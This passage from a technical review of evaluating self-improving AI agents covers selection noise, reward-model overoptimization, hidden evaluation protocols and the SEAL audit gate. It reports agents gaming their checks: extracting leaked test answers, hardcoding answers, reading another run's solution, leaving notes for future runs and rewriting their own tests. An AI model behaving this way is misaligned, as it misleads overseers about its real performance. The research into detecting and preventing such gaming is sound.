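About two thirds of the prompts will therefore score between 0.55 and 0.65. But the loop reports only the best prompt, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best score will be near 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.049 ≈ 0.72. The same prompt will score about 0.60 on fresh examples, so there will be a data gap of 0.12 even without overfitting or a flaw in the metric.

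The table shows the expected best score for other numbers of candidates and examples. Every candidate is truly at 0.60.

| Candidates | 100 examples | 400 examples | 1,600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the excess, while testing ten times as many candidates increases it only moderately. The calculation assumes that chance affects each candidate's score independently. In a real loop, many candidates are small edits of one another and succeed on the same examples, so the excess is usually smaller.

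Luck also makes the loop reject good changes. Once the loop has kept a prompt that scored 0.72 by luck, a new prompt with a true score of 0.65 has only about a 6% chance of beating it on 100 examples. The loop will probably discard the new prompt, even though its true score is five points higher than the current prompt's. This looks like a plateau, and the team may conclude that the agent can't find better prompts.

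Scoring every candidate on the same examples makes comparisons more reliable. If two equally good prompts give different results on only 10 of 100 shared examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √10 / 100 ≈ 0.03. On separate sets of 100 examples, it would be about 0.07. A loop that draws new examples for each candidate will therefore more often select a worse candidate because its examples were easier.

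### When the true score turns down

Selection noise only keeps the true score from improving, but optimising against a flawed metric can lower it, and more examples don't prevent this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the best-known description of how the true score changes during such optimisation. A large "gold" reward model, which is a model that scores answers, was used in place of human judges, and smaller proxy reward models were trained on its judgments. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

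They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The experiments measured how far each method had moved the outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after optimisation. With d for the square root of that divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model, the curves follow

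best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both formulas describe a gain that rises, peaks and then declines.

The constants in these examples are invented to illustrate the shape of the curves. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1 and peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5. It falls back to zero at d = 5, where the optimised answers are no better than those of the starting model. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = exp(α/β − 1) ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

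Best-of-n moves along its curve very slowly because its KL divergence is only log n − (n − 1)/n. In the example, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per question, and returning to zero would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each training step starts from a model that earlier steps have already changed. An agent that keeps editing its own surviving versions is similar.

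The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to its logarithm, which made the gold score predictable. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at any given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score.

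*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts served as the true score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, which suggests that overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. Discouraging long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

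The constants also depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a law that includes this number. In their tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. It held for best-of-n and for a second method, and it also held when they added noise to the labels.

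In all three papers, a model stands in for the human judges, so the true score is easy to measure at every point. A team that relies on human labels will have only a few points on the curve. An agent that rewrites code also has no obvious KL divergence to plot, and a single bug in its evaluator can produce a sudden jump that no smooth formula predicts. The curves are a reason to expect a peak, but a team can't use them to predict the round at which its own loop will reach one.

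### Self-reported and hidden scores in AIRA2

Agents that build machine-learning models are a good test of how selection goes wrong in practice because they run for days and choose among many candidates. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 competitions from Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, into a benchmark for such agents. Kaggle shows competitors a public leaderboard during a contest and ranks them at the end on a private one. *MLE-bench* grades agents against the private leaderboard because human competitors sometimes overfit to the public one.

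In one experiment, an agent built on GPT-4o had 100 hours per competition, and the attempt it considered best was graded every hour. It won more medals with more time, but the count sometimes fell from one hour to the next because the agent's selection method was imperfect and could replace a better attempt with a worse one.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how the method of choosing a final submission affected the results of their system, AIRA-dojo. The system normally chose the submission by its score on validation data. Choosing by test score instead raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of this gain is selection noise, because a submission chosen by its test score tends to have been lucky on the test set. Performance on the test set also declined during long runs, which earlier researchers called overfitting.

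Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, suspected that the evaluation was at fault. In their March 2026 paper they describe a successor to AIRA-dojo in which eight agents work in parallel, each with its own processor, and build on one another's programs. Its evaluation protocol, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works in four steps:

1. Before the run, the system splits the labelled data once, at random. The agents train their models on 80%, another 10% forms the search set, and the last 10% is for the final choice. Every candidate in every run uses the same split.
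2. An agent submits a program, and a separate container scores it on the search set. The agent sees the score but never the labels.
3. When the search ends, the system picks the version with the best score on the last 10%, which neither the agents nor the search has used.
4. The competition's test set grades that version.

For comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the same system without the protocol, so each agent chose its own data split, wrote its own evaluation code and reported its own score. Both versions attempted 30 MLE-bench competitions with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The table shows mean percentile ranks and standard errors on the human leaderboards, where 100 is first place.

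| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 ± 4.3 |
| Hidden and fixed | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

In the text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues say the protocol added 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, but the figures in their table give 15.0 and 19.7. They don't explain the discrepancy. By either set of figures, the protocol helped considerably, even though it withheld 20% of the labelled data from training.

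The evidence that self-reported scores make performance decline over a long run is much weaker. The fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the standard errors, and the share of runs that won a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5% over the same two days. A safer conclusion is that performance stopped improving. The hidden protocol was already 16.5 points ahead after three hours, so most of its advantage didn't depend on a long search.

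Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noise caused the gap, rather than memorisation of the data. Self-reporting agents each used their own split, so an ordinary program could win because it was scored on an easy one. To check for memorisation, the team took runs under the hidden protocol and chose the final version once by its score on the search set and once by its score on the unused 10%. If the loop had overfitted to the search set, test results for versions chosen by search score should have worsened as the run went on. Instead, they kept improving, and the choice of set made little difference. Choosing by test score would have added only about four points of percentile rank.

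This is good evidence that the hidden protocol kept overfitting small, but weaker evidence about the self-reporting agents, which could see all their labels, while agents under the protocol couldn't see the search set's labels. The protocol also changed several things at once: it fixed the split, hid the labels, removed the evaluation code from the agents' control and separated the search from the final choice. A run with a fixed split but visible labels would show how much each change contributes. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

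Some evaluators also had bugs. The appendix describes one from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether it was a tie. The metric was log-loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions. The agent's code stored the correct outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned 0.0 for any predictions. A search that relied on the agent's reported score would keep this program as its best for the rest of the run, because no later program could beat a perfect score.

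Testing the evaluator on uninformative predictions would have caught the bug in seconds. A program that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third should have a log-loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10, so a score of 0.0 means the evaluator is broken.

Hidden evaluation does not help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. AIRA2 beat the published record on 11 of the 20 research tasks in AIRS-Bench, but when Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the winning code, they judged only six of these results clean. On a financial question-answering task, the agent had downloaded the benchmark's repository, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored 1.0, against a record of 0.78. Leaked answers raise the test score, so a small or even negative data gap doesn't prove that an improvement is real.

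### Two coding agents and a fixed metric

In AIRA2's comparison, the self-reporting agents controlled their own evaluation. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) removed that control and found that a fixed metric still allowed memorisation. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5, started from an almost empty program. The program had to identify, from a rough speech-recognition transcript, which verses of the Quran someone had recited, and split the transcript by verse.

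The metric is the sum of three errors: naming the wrong verses, assigning words to the wrong verse, and failing to reject recordings that aren't recitations. Lower scores are better, and the starting program scores 2.0. Each agent had three runs, each limited to an hour or 30 experiments, and kept a change only if the score improved. The agents could read the metric but not edit it.

In the first experiment, the agents optimised on all 258 recordings, with no test set. The score report printed the correct verse numbers for every recording the program got wrong. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 iterations with an average score of 0.078 and no verse numbers stored in its code. Codex ran 16 to 30 iterations and reached a better score of 0.007, but its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers. One program mapped a single garbled transcript to its verse. Codex's scores after 13 iterations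 were between 0.026 and 0.044, so much of its final lead came from later iterations, in which it turned the remaining errors into special cases.

Another warning sign was available without a test set. When Askarbekuly and colleagues ran the metric on the reference answers, the answers scored about 0.008 instead of a perfect 0, because the labels on two recordings were inconsistent. Two of the Codex programs scored lower, at 0.006 and 0.005. A program that beats the reference answers must be fitting errors in the labels or the metric, so scoring those answers before a run starts is worthwhile.

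The second experiment used 151 recordings as the search set and kept 107 as a test set. The score report no longer included the correct answers, both agents were told that the test set existed, and each run was isolated from the others. Codex's programs no longer contained the verse numbers. The last column leaves out the error for failing to reject a recording.

| Run | Search score | Test score | Data gap | Test score without rejection errors |
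|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.079 |

Codex's average data gap was about 4.5 times Claude Code's, as Askarbekuly and colleagues had predicted, but a single recording accounts for most of the difference. The test set had only two recordings that weren't recitations, so failing to reject one of them added 0.5 to the score of Codex's second run. Without that error, the average gaps are 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, and Codex has the better average test score.

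A large data gap doesn't mean that a program is bad. Codex's third program had twice the gap of Claude Code's first but almost the same test score. Its gap was larger because it had reached a much lower error on the search set. A team choosing between programs should compare their test scores and use the gap to judge how far to trust the search score.

Less controlled runs with a third agent, Cursor, support the same point with the opposite result. Its programs did better on the test set than on the search set in all three runs (0.305 against 0.388 in the first), yet they had the worst test scores apart from those with a rejection error. Askarbekuly and colleagues attribute this to stopping early. That would explain a gap near zero, but an advantage on the test set in every run suggests that the test recordings may also have been slightly easier. If so, the other agents' gaps understate how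 much they overfitted.

Askarbekuly and colleagues made all four changes at once, so the study can't show which one ended the memorisation. It does show that information can reach an agent by more than one route. In an early attempt at the second experiment, a Codex run used a shared version-control database to read another agent's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its persistent memory. The team discarded the contaminated runs and gave each new run a fresh copy of the files with no shared history.

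This experiment measured only the gap between the two data sets, since the same human-written metric scored both. It gives little evidence of how well the metric reflects what the app's users want. Both agents independently flagged the human reference label for the same recording as wrong, and a person who checked it agreed.

### Recording the curves

A team can reconstruct the curves after a run if it saves every version along the way. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) did this in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, a study of how short statements of values in an agent's instructions affect the programs it writes. Each run had 15 iterations, and the agent had to commit its code (save it in the version history) at the end of each one. A separate program then scored all 15 commits on held-out data that had never been in the agent's workspace. This scoring happened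 after the run, so the agent couldn't react to the results.

A team with a generated metric can follow the same method, with human labels added.

1. Set aside the test examples before the run and store them where the agent can't read them. Search the agent's files for leaked answers, as Liang and colleagues did with scripts that looked for test identifiers and for numbers from answer keys.
2. Score the starting version on both sets, and score the reference answers and some random outputs with the generated metric. This exposes a shift in conditions or a broken evaluator before the loop begins.
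3. Save the program after every iteration, together with the metric, the examples and the random seeds that produced its score. Save rejected candidates too, since their scores show how many attempts the winner had to beat and how widely they varied.
4. After the run, score every saved program on both sets with one fixed version of the metric. If the metric changed during the run, plot the original scores separately.
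5. Have people label test outputs from a few versions, such as the first, the last and two in between. With 100 outputs each, four versions need 400 labels, while labelling all 15 would need 1,500. Use the same inputs for every version, and have the labellers work blind.
6. Repeat the whole run if the budget allows. Liang and colleagues ran each condition ten times and plotted the average with its standard error, because the curve from a single run can rise or fall by chance.

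The meaning of a gap between training and test scores depends on how the test data differ from the training data. For the tile game 2048, Liang and colleagues tested on 30 new games of the same kind, so a gap there would point to overfitting or luck. For a formula-finding task, they tested on inputs outside the range the agent had seen. A gap in that task also reflects the added difficulty of extrapolating, which a team could mistake for overfitting if it didn't know how the sets differed.

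A team may also be tempted to ship the earlier version that scored highest on the held-out curve, which biases the test score just as choosing among five finalists did in the first section. Repeated choices make the test set less reliable, and a later section gives bounds on how quickly this happens. The team should either decide how it will pick the final version before it sees the curve, or keep another set of examples to score the version it picks.

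## When the agent edits its own tests as it goes

Unlike the speech-recognition agents in the last section, which could only read their metric, the agents in Guo and colleagues' experiments could rewrite theirs. Guo and colleagues call the difference between the self-score and the deployment score the verifier–deployment gap. They show how wide it can get and test what kind of check stops an agent from replacing a good program with a worse one.

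### Ten rounds of Atari

The programs in these experiments play old Atari console games. They are ordinary code, with no neural network to train, but they can become elaborate. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks and scores points for breaking them. The Breakout program in *Learning Beyond Gradients* ended up with detectors for the ball and the paddle, a prediction of where the ball would land, and a check for getting stuck in a loop.

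Each run starts with a weak policy and a first set of tests written by the agent. In each of ten rounds, the agent edits both `policy.py` and `tests.py`. Running the tests produces a self-score between 0 and 1, which the agent sees. The framework also runs the policy through 30 hidden games, six for each of five random seeds, and records the average game score. The hidden games behave slightly differently from the ones the agent knows, in ways it can't observe. For instance, the console may repeat the last button press instead of carrying out the new one.

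Seven models each played five games. All 35 combinations finished with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final policies did worse in the hidden games than random play. Six of those 15 were in Pong, where they scored −21, losing every point.

Some of this gap would exist even with good tests that never changed, because the hidden games differ from the ones the agent practised on. Scoring the same policies with and without the altered controls would show how much each cause contributes. The hidden evaluation follows the same rules in every round, so when a policy's hidden score falls sharply during a run, the cause is probably the agent making the policy worse rather than the altered controls.

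### Never finding a good policy, and losing one

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can end up with a high self-score and a poor policy. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a policy that works. Suppose its Breakout program moves the paddle towards the ball's current position, and its tests place the ball to the left and check that the paddle moves left. The program misses fast balls because it should move to where the ball will land, but it passes every test, so the agent has no reason to look for a better approach.

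In a failure to retain, the agent finds a good policy and loses it in a later edit. Suppose it adds a landing prediction that works, then rewrites the prediction and gets the bounce off the side wall wrong. Some old tests now fail. The agent assumes the new calculation is correct, so it changes the tests' expected values to match. Updating outdated tests is often right in ordinary software maintenance, but here it removes the only evidence of the mistake.

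Either failure can happen without intent to cheat. In each, a single wrong belief shapes both the policy and the tests, as with the invoices sorted by the wrong date in the first section.

In one Breakout run, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash twice found and lost a better policy than the one it ended with. Its hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The agent had no sign of these drops because its self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout.

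Weaker models more often damaged strategies they had already found, even as they kept passing easy tests. Stronger models did this less often but still misjudged how their policies would perform in the hidden games. The problem was most common where the agent had to learn by trial and error what the game rewards. A team that can state its objective clearly may therefore see fewer failures to discover what is rewarded, but it could still lose a good program to a later edit.

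### Two rules that didn't help

Guo and colleagues tested two rules restricting how the agent may change its tests, using six models on Breakout. The first allowed the tests to become stricter but not visibly weaker. The second required each new policy to beat a trivial baseline. With each rule, four of the six models ended with a lower average hidden score than with no rule, while final self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00.

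The rule about stricter tests would stop an agent from deleting failing tests, but it doesn't make the tests relevant. An agent can add fifty demanding tests about slow balls in the middle of the screen and learn nothing about how it handles fast ones near the wall. The rule may even do harm if it protects a mistaken test, because the agent must then keep passing it. The baseline rule is too lenient. If the current policy scores 18 and a trivial one scores 2, a candidate that scores 7 passes despite losing most of what the agent had achieved.

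With only three runs per condition, it is hard to tell whether the rules made results worse or made no difference. Either way, neither rule compares the new policy with the one it would replace, under conditions that matter.

### SEAL, line by line

The Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL, makes that comparison. The agent still writes and uses its own tests, but a separate audit decides whether its edits survive. In outline:

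```
incumbent = current policy and tests
for each round:
    candidate = the agent's edited policy and tests
    old = hidden_audit(incumbent)
    new = hidden_audit(candidate)
    if new >= old - slack:
        incumbent = candidate
        tell the agent "accepted"
    else:
        tell the agent "rejected"
```

The incumbent is the version that the loop would use if the run stopped now. The agent edits a copy, called the candidate, so nothing is lost if the candidate is worse. The audit then scores both versions on hidden runs. The audit is part of the program that manages the loop, and the agent cannot read or edit it.

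The slack allows for chance, since two equally good policies will rarely get identical scores. Without it, the audit would reject about half of all harmless edits. With an incumbent at 13 and a slack of 2, a candidate needs a score of at least 11 to pass.

The agent learns only whether the audit accepted its candidate. After a rejection, both the policy and the tests revert to the incumbent's versions. Restoring only the policy would leave the agent with tests it had rewritten to suit the rejected policy.

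The slack also lets small losses add up. If the slack is one point and each candidate scores one point below the last, every candidate will pass the audit, and after ten rounds the policy's score will have dropped by ten points. A team could prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best version accepted so far.

### What the audit added

On Breakout, SEAL had a higher final average hidden score than the unprotected loop for all six models. The largest reported difference was for Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 7.9 with the unprotected loop and 30.0 with SEAL. SEAL also beat both rules about tests.

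Guo and colleagues then ran the same audit but told the agent its numerical score after each rejection. SEAL did better than this version with five models and equally well with the sixth. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 with the one-bit answer and 12.7 with the scores. An agent that sees scores can tune its program to the audit, which would explain why SEAL did better, though a difference that large from three runs may be partly luck.

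The number of attempts varied between conditions in these comparisons, so a further experiment gave every condition the same number. It also added a plain rollback gate, which can reject a candidate and restore the old version but doesn't use an outside audit. The table shows final hidden scores on Breakout.

| Model | No gate | Plain rollback gate | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
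| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average fall from the best score of the run | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Adding the last row to the averages gives the best scores the agents reached during a run: 14.6 without a gate, 14.4 with plain rollback and 15.8 with SEAL. The agents found policies of similar quality in all three conditions, but without a gate they lost nearly half of their best score.

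Plain rollback accounts for 6.2 of the 7.7 points that SEAL gained over the loop with no gate. Guo and colleagues conclude that self-improving agents need an acceptance signal from outside their control. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that an agent needs a way to keep its old version when a new one looks worse, and that an outside audit helps a little more. They call the experiment a pilot, and SEAL's average lead of 1.5 points over rollback across four models could easily change with more runs. In one replay in the paper, the policy from the rollback gate scored 5 and SEAL's scored 32, but a single game is much weaker evidence than the averages.

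SEAL can also keep the wrong policy. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted two early candidates. The second scored higher than the first on the audit (14.2 versus 12.7) but lower in the hidden deployment games (13.8 versus 17.6). The audit covers a limited number of games, and the worse policy happened to score higher in them. SEAL then rejected the next 19 candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. The rejections prevented further damage, but SEAL could not return to the policy that had scored 17.6 because it keeps only the current one.

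Guo and colleagues also tried SEAL on three more games with four models. It scored higher than the unprotected loop in nine of the twelve comparisons, the same in two and slightly lower in one. Many of the gains are uncertain. Gemini-3-Flash's score on Ms. Pac-Man rose from 1,572 without SEAL to 1,713 with it, but the unprotected score has a half-range (half the distance between the best and worst run) of 1,652. The ranges overlap in five of the eight comparisons that report them. In Pong, the two models that improved still lost, at −4 and −6. The other two lost every point with or without SEAL, since an audit can only preserve a good policy once the agent has found one.

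The hidden evaluation in AIRA2 supports the same conclusion for machine-learning tasks. Games are unusually easy to audit, though, because another hundred hidden runs require only computing time. To do a similar audit, the team with the complaint replies would need people to label replies from every candidate.

### A limit on every acceptance rule

A gate can make two mistakes. It can reject a harmless change, or accept a regression, meaning a change that makes the program worse. Guo and colleagues give a lower limit for the two error rates combined:

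P(reject a harmless change) + P(accept a regression) ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of results the gate receives after a harmless change and after a regression. It is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any outcome, such as "the score fell by more than five points". TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

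To prove this, let H be the probability that the gate accepts a harmless change and R the probability that it accepts a regression. The left side is (1 − H) + R, which equals 1 − (H − R). H − R can't be larger than TV because TV is the largest such difference.

Suppose people label 100 replies from the complaint team's current prompt and 100 from a candidate. The current prompt produces good replies 60% of the time, as does a harmless candidate, while a regression produces them 50% of the time. The measured difference between the two prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The total variation distance (TV) between two normal distributions with that standard deviation and means 0.10 apart is about 0.52, so the rates of rejecting a harmless candidate and accepting a regression must add up to at least 0.48.

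A slack of 0.05, halfway between no change and a fall of 0.10, reaches that limit. The gate then rejects about 24% of harmless changes and accepts about 24% of regressions. A larger slack would reject fewer harmless changes, but it would increase the share of regressions accepted by more. With 400 labels per prompt, the standard deviation halves and each error rate falls to about 8%. Testing ten candidates would then take 4,400 labels, including 400 for the starting prompt.

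Now suppose the gate's only input is whether the agent's own tests all pass, and that they do so after 98% of harmless changes and 95% of regressions. The total variation distance is 0.03, so the gate's two error rates add up to at least 0.97. No rule based on this input can do much better than a coin flip, which would give a total of 1.00, because the test result barely depends on whether the program got worse.

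The limit depends on how informative the evidence is, regardless of who wrote it. Good self-written tests could have a large TV, and the success of the plain rollback gate suggests that an agent can have useful evidence without an outside audit. The limit also assumes one kind of harmless change and one kind of regression, with fixed probabilities for the evidence the gate receives. If the agent adapts its edits to the audit, regressions will look more like harmless changes, and a TV measured at the start will be too high. Finally, the limit adds the two error rates without accounting for how common regressions are or how much damage each one does.

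### When a model debugs against its own tests

Self-written tests can mislead a model even if it never revises them. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, gave four models short Python problems. Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the problem description, ran the program on the tests, and revised the program if any test failed. For comparison, the models also debugged with the benchmark's correct tests. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of 164 basic problems, after up to two revisions. For each revision, the model received each failing input with the expected and actual outputs.

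| Model | First attempt | Revised with correct tests | Revised with its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

All four models improved when given correct tests and got worse when they used tests they had written themselves. The tests' inputs were nearly always valid, but the expected outputs were often wrong. For GPT-4o on these problems, about 90% of the expected outputs were right, but only 59% of the ten-test sets had no wrong expected outputs. Asking for 20 tests reduced that share to 48%.

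A few wrong tests can make most failures false alarms when most programs are already right. If a model gets 88 of 100 programs right and 41% of the test sets contain a mistake, spread evenly over the problems, about 36 correct programs will fail. Only 12 programs are wrong, so at least three in four failures will be false alarms. The true share is probably lower, because models tend to write wrong tests for the problems they find hard to solve. Even so, on both sets of basic problems, correct programs failed the model's tests more often than wrong ones did.

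In one case, GPT-4o had written a correct function, but one of its own tests expected the answer 1 where the problem description implied 4. The model changed its correct interpretation of the problem to match the test and broke the function.

On LiveCodeBench's competition problems, which are harder, GPT-4o solved only 46.0% at the first attempt, so a failed test was more often a sign of a real bug. Telling the model only that its program had failed raised the score to 49.3% after one revision, but showing it the failing tests as well raised it only to 46.4%. The bare verdict did better for a different reason than in SEAL, because the details were often wrong and the model relied on them to decide what to change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing overall from bare verdicts and lost 6.5 points after two revisions with details.

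Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried hiding the expected outputs and verdicts from the model. It saw only the test inputs and the values of the program's variables during execution, and had to judge whether they made sense. This avoided most of the damage. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on MBPP+, another set of basic problems, though Llama 3 70B's fell by 1.6 points. A model can therefore benefit from running code on inputs it wrote, even when it can't reliably predict the right outputs.

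Newer models seem to use many of their tests in a similar way. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 attempts to fix the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The agents' test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check a condition. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote a new test file on only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote one on 97.6%.

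Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, so the study also changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage test writing. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The tests these agents wrote apparently did little harm or measurable good. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests. Each attempt also began from the original code, so mistakes could not carry over from one attempt to the next, whereas in the Atari runs they could.

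Imperfect tests may still be useful. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system for fixing software issues that counts a generated test as correct only if it behaves properly before and after the official fix. On average, between 23% and 46% of its tests met this standard, compared with 13% for a plain prompt, and the paper reports that such tests can still substantially improve the results. This may differ from the debugging experiments because a wrong test does less harm when a system weighs it with other evidence than when the system must change the program to pass it.

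### When a model trains on code it has approved

A model's own judgments can also determine what its next version is trained on. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested this over five rounds with four small code models. In each round, the model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. Some runs had no filter. Others used a fixed external filter that either checked that the code compiled or removed short and repetitive programs. In the remaining runs, the model reviewed its own code. It wrote 20,000 programs and kept either the quarter most predictable to it or the quarter it most strongly rated "good" rather than "bad".

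The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+. For each kind of filter, it gives the version that finished highest on HumanEval+.

| Model | Start | No filter | Outside filter | Own review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
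| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model scored far lower at the end of training than at the start, whichever filter it used. The scores alone don't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable training of this kind needs verification from outside the model. Self-review gave the highest final score on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no filter. The final scores are also noisy. When SantaCoder used its own good-or-bad ratings, its score rose from 6.1% to 10.4% between the fourth and fifth rounds.

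The programs that each filter let through give better evidence about self-review. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 33.4% of the unfiltered programs passed a check for whether they could run. The share was 89.8% after the compile filter and 32.0% after the model's own review, which discarded three quarters of the programs. By this measure, the review achieved nothing. But the compile filter didn't stop the model from getting worse either, because a program can run and still give wrong answers. A filter that used correct unit tests would be a fairer trial of outside verification.

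Song and colleagues also prove that self-review becomes useless once the reviewer is equally likely to accept anything the model tends to write. The filter multiplies each program's share of the output by its chance of acceptance. Suppose 30% of the programs are correct. If the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the share of correct programs in the training data is

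0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%

If the reviewer accepts 25% of both, the share is 0.075 / 0.25 = 30%, the same as with no review. Its TV, as used in the previous limit, is zero. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is usefully strict.

A related result applies when an AI reviewer closely imitates a good outside reviewer. Let ε be the largest difference between their chances of accepting any given program, and let z be the share of the model's output that the outside reviewer would accept. The training data selected by the AI reviewer then differs from what the outside reviewer would have selected by at most ε / z in total variation distance. With ε = 0.02 and z = 0.30, that is at most 7%. If the model deteriorates late in a run until only 4% of its output is acceptable, the limit rises to 50%, even though the AI reviewer is as accurate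 as before.

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* is more hopeful, deriving error bounds under which a model that filters its output by its own confidence can avoid collapse, even with no real data. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues' proof assumes a reviewer that can no longer tell good programs from bad ones. A team can test for this by adding programs known to be correct and programs with known bugs to each round's batch. If the reviewer accepts both kinds at the same rate, it is no longer filtering for correctness.

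## Keeping a held-out check informative

SEAL protected good programs by scoring every candidate on games that the agent couldn't see. But if results on hidden examples keep determining what an agent tries next, its programs gradually come to fit those examples too, and their scores stop being evidence of how they would do on new ones.

### Adaptive reuse

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an agent submits 1,000 programs that guess every answer at random. It learns only each program's score. The luckiest program will score about 55%, which is ordinary selection noise. The agent can then take the roughly 500 programs that scored above 50% and submit a new program that gives their majority answer. Those 500 programs are right on about 51.3% of the questions on average, and the vote combines their small advantages into a score of about 71%. The new program would still be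 right only half the time on new questions.

For a program written before the agent saw any scores, the margin of error would be about three points. That margin doesn't apply to the voting program, because the agent built it from earlier results on the same questions, a practice called adaptive reuse. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used a similar attack to test leaderboards for machine-learning competitions.

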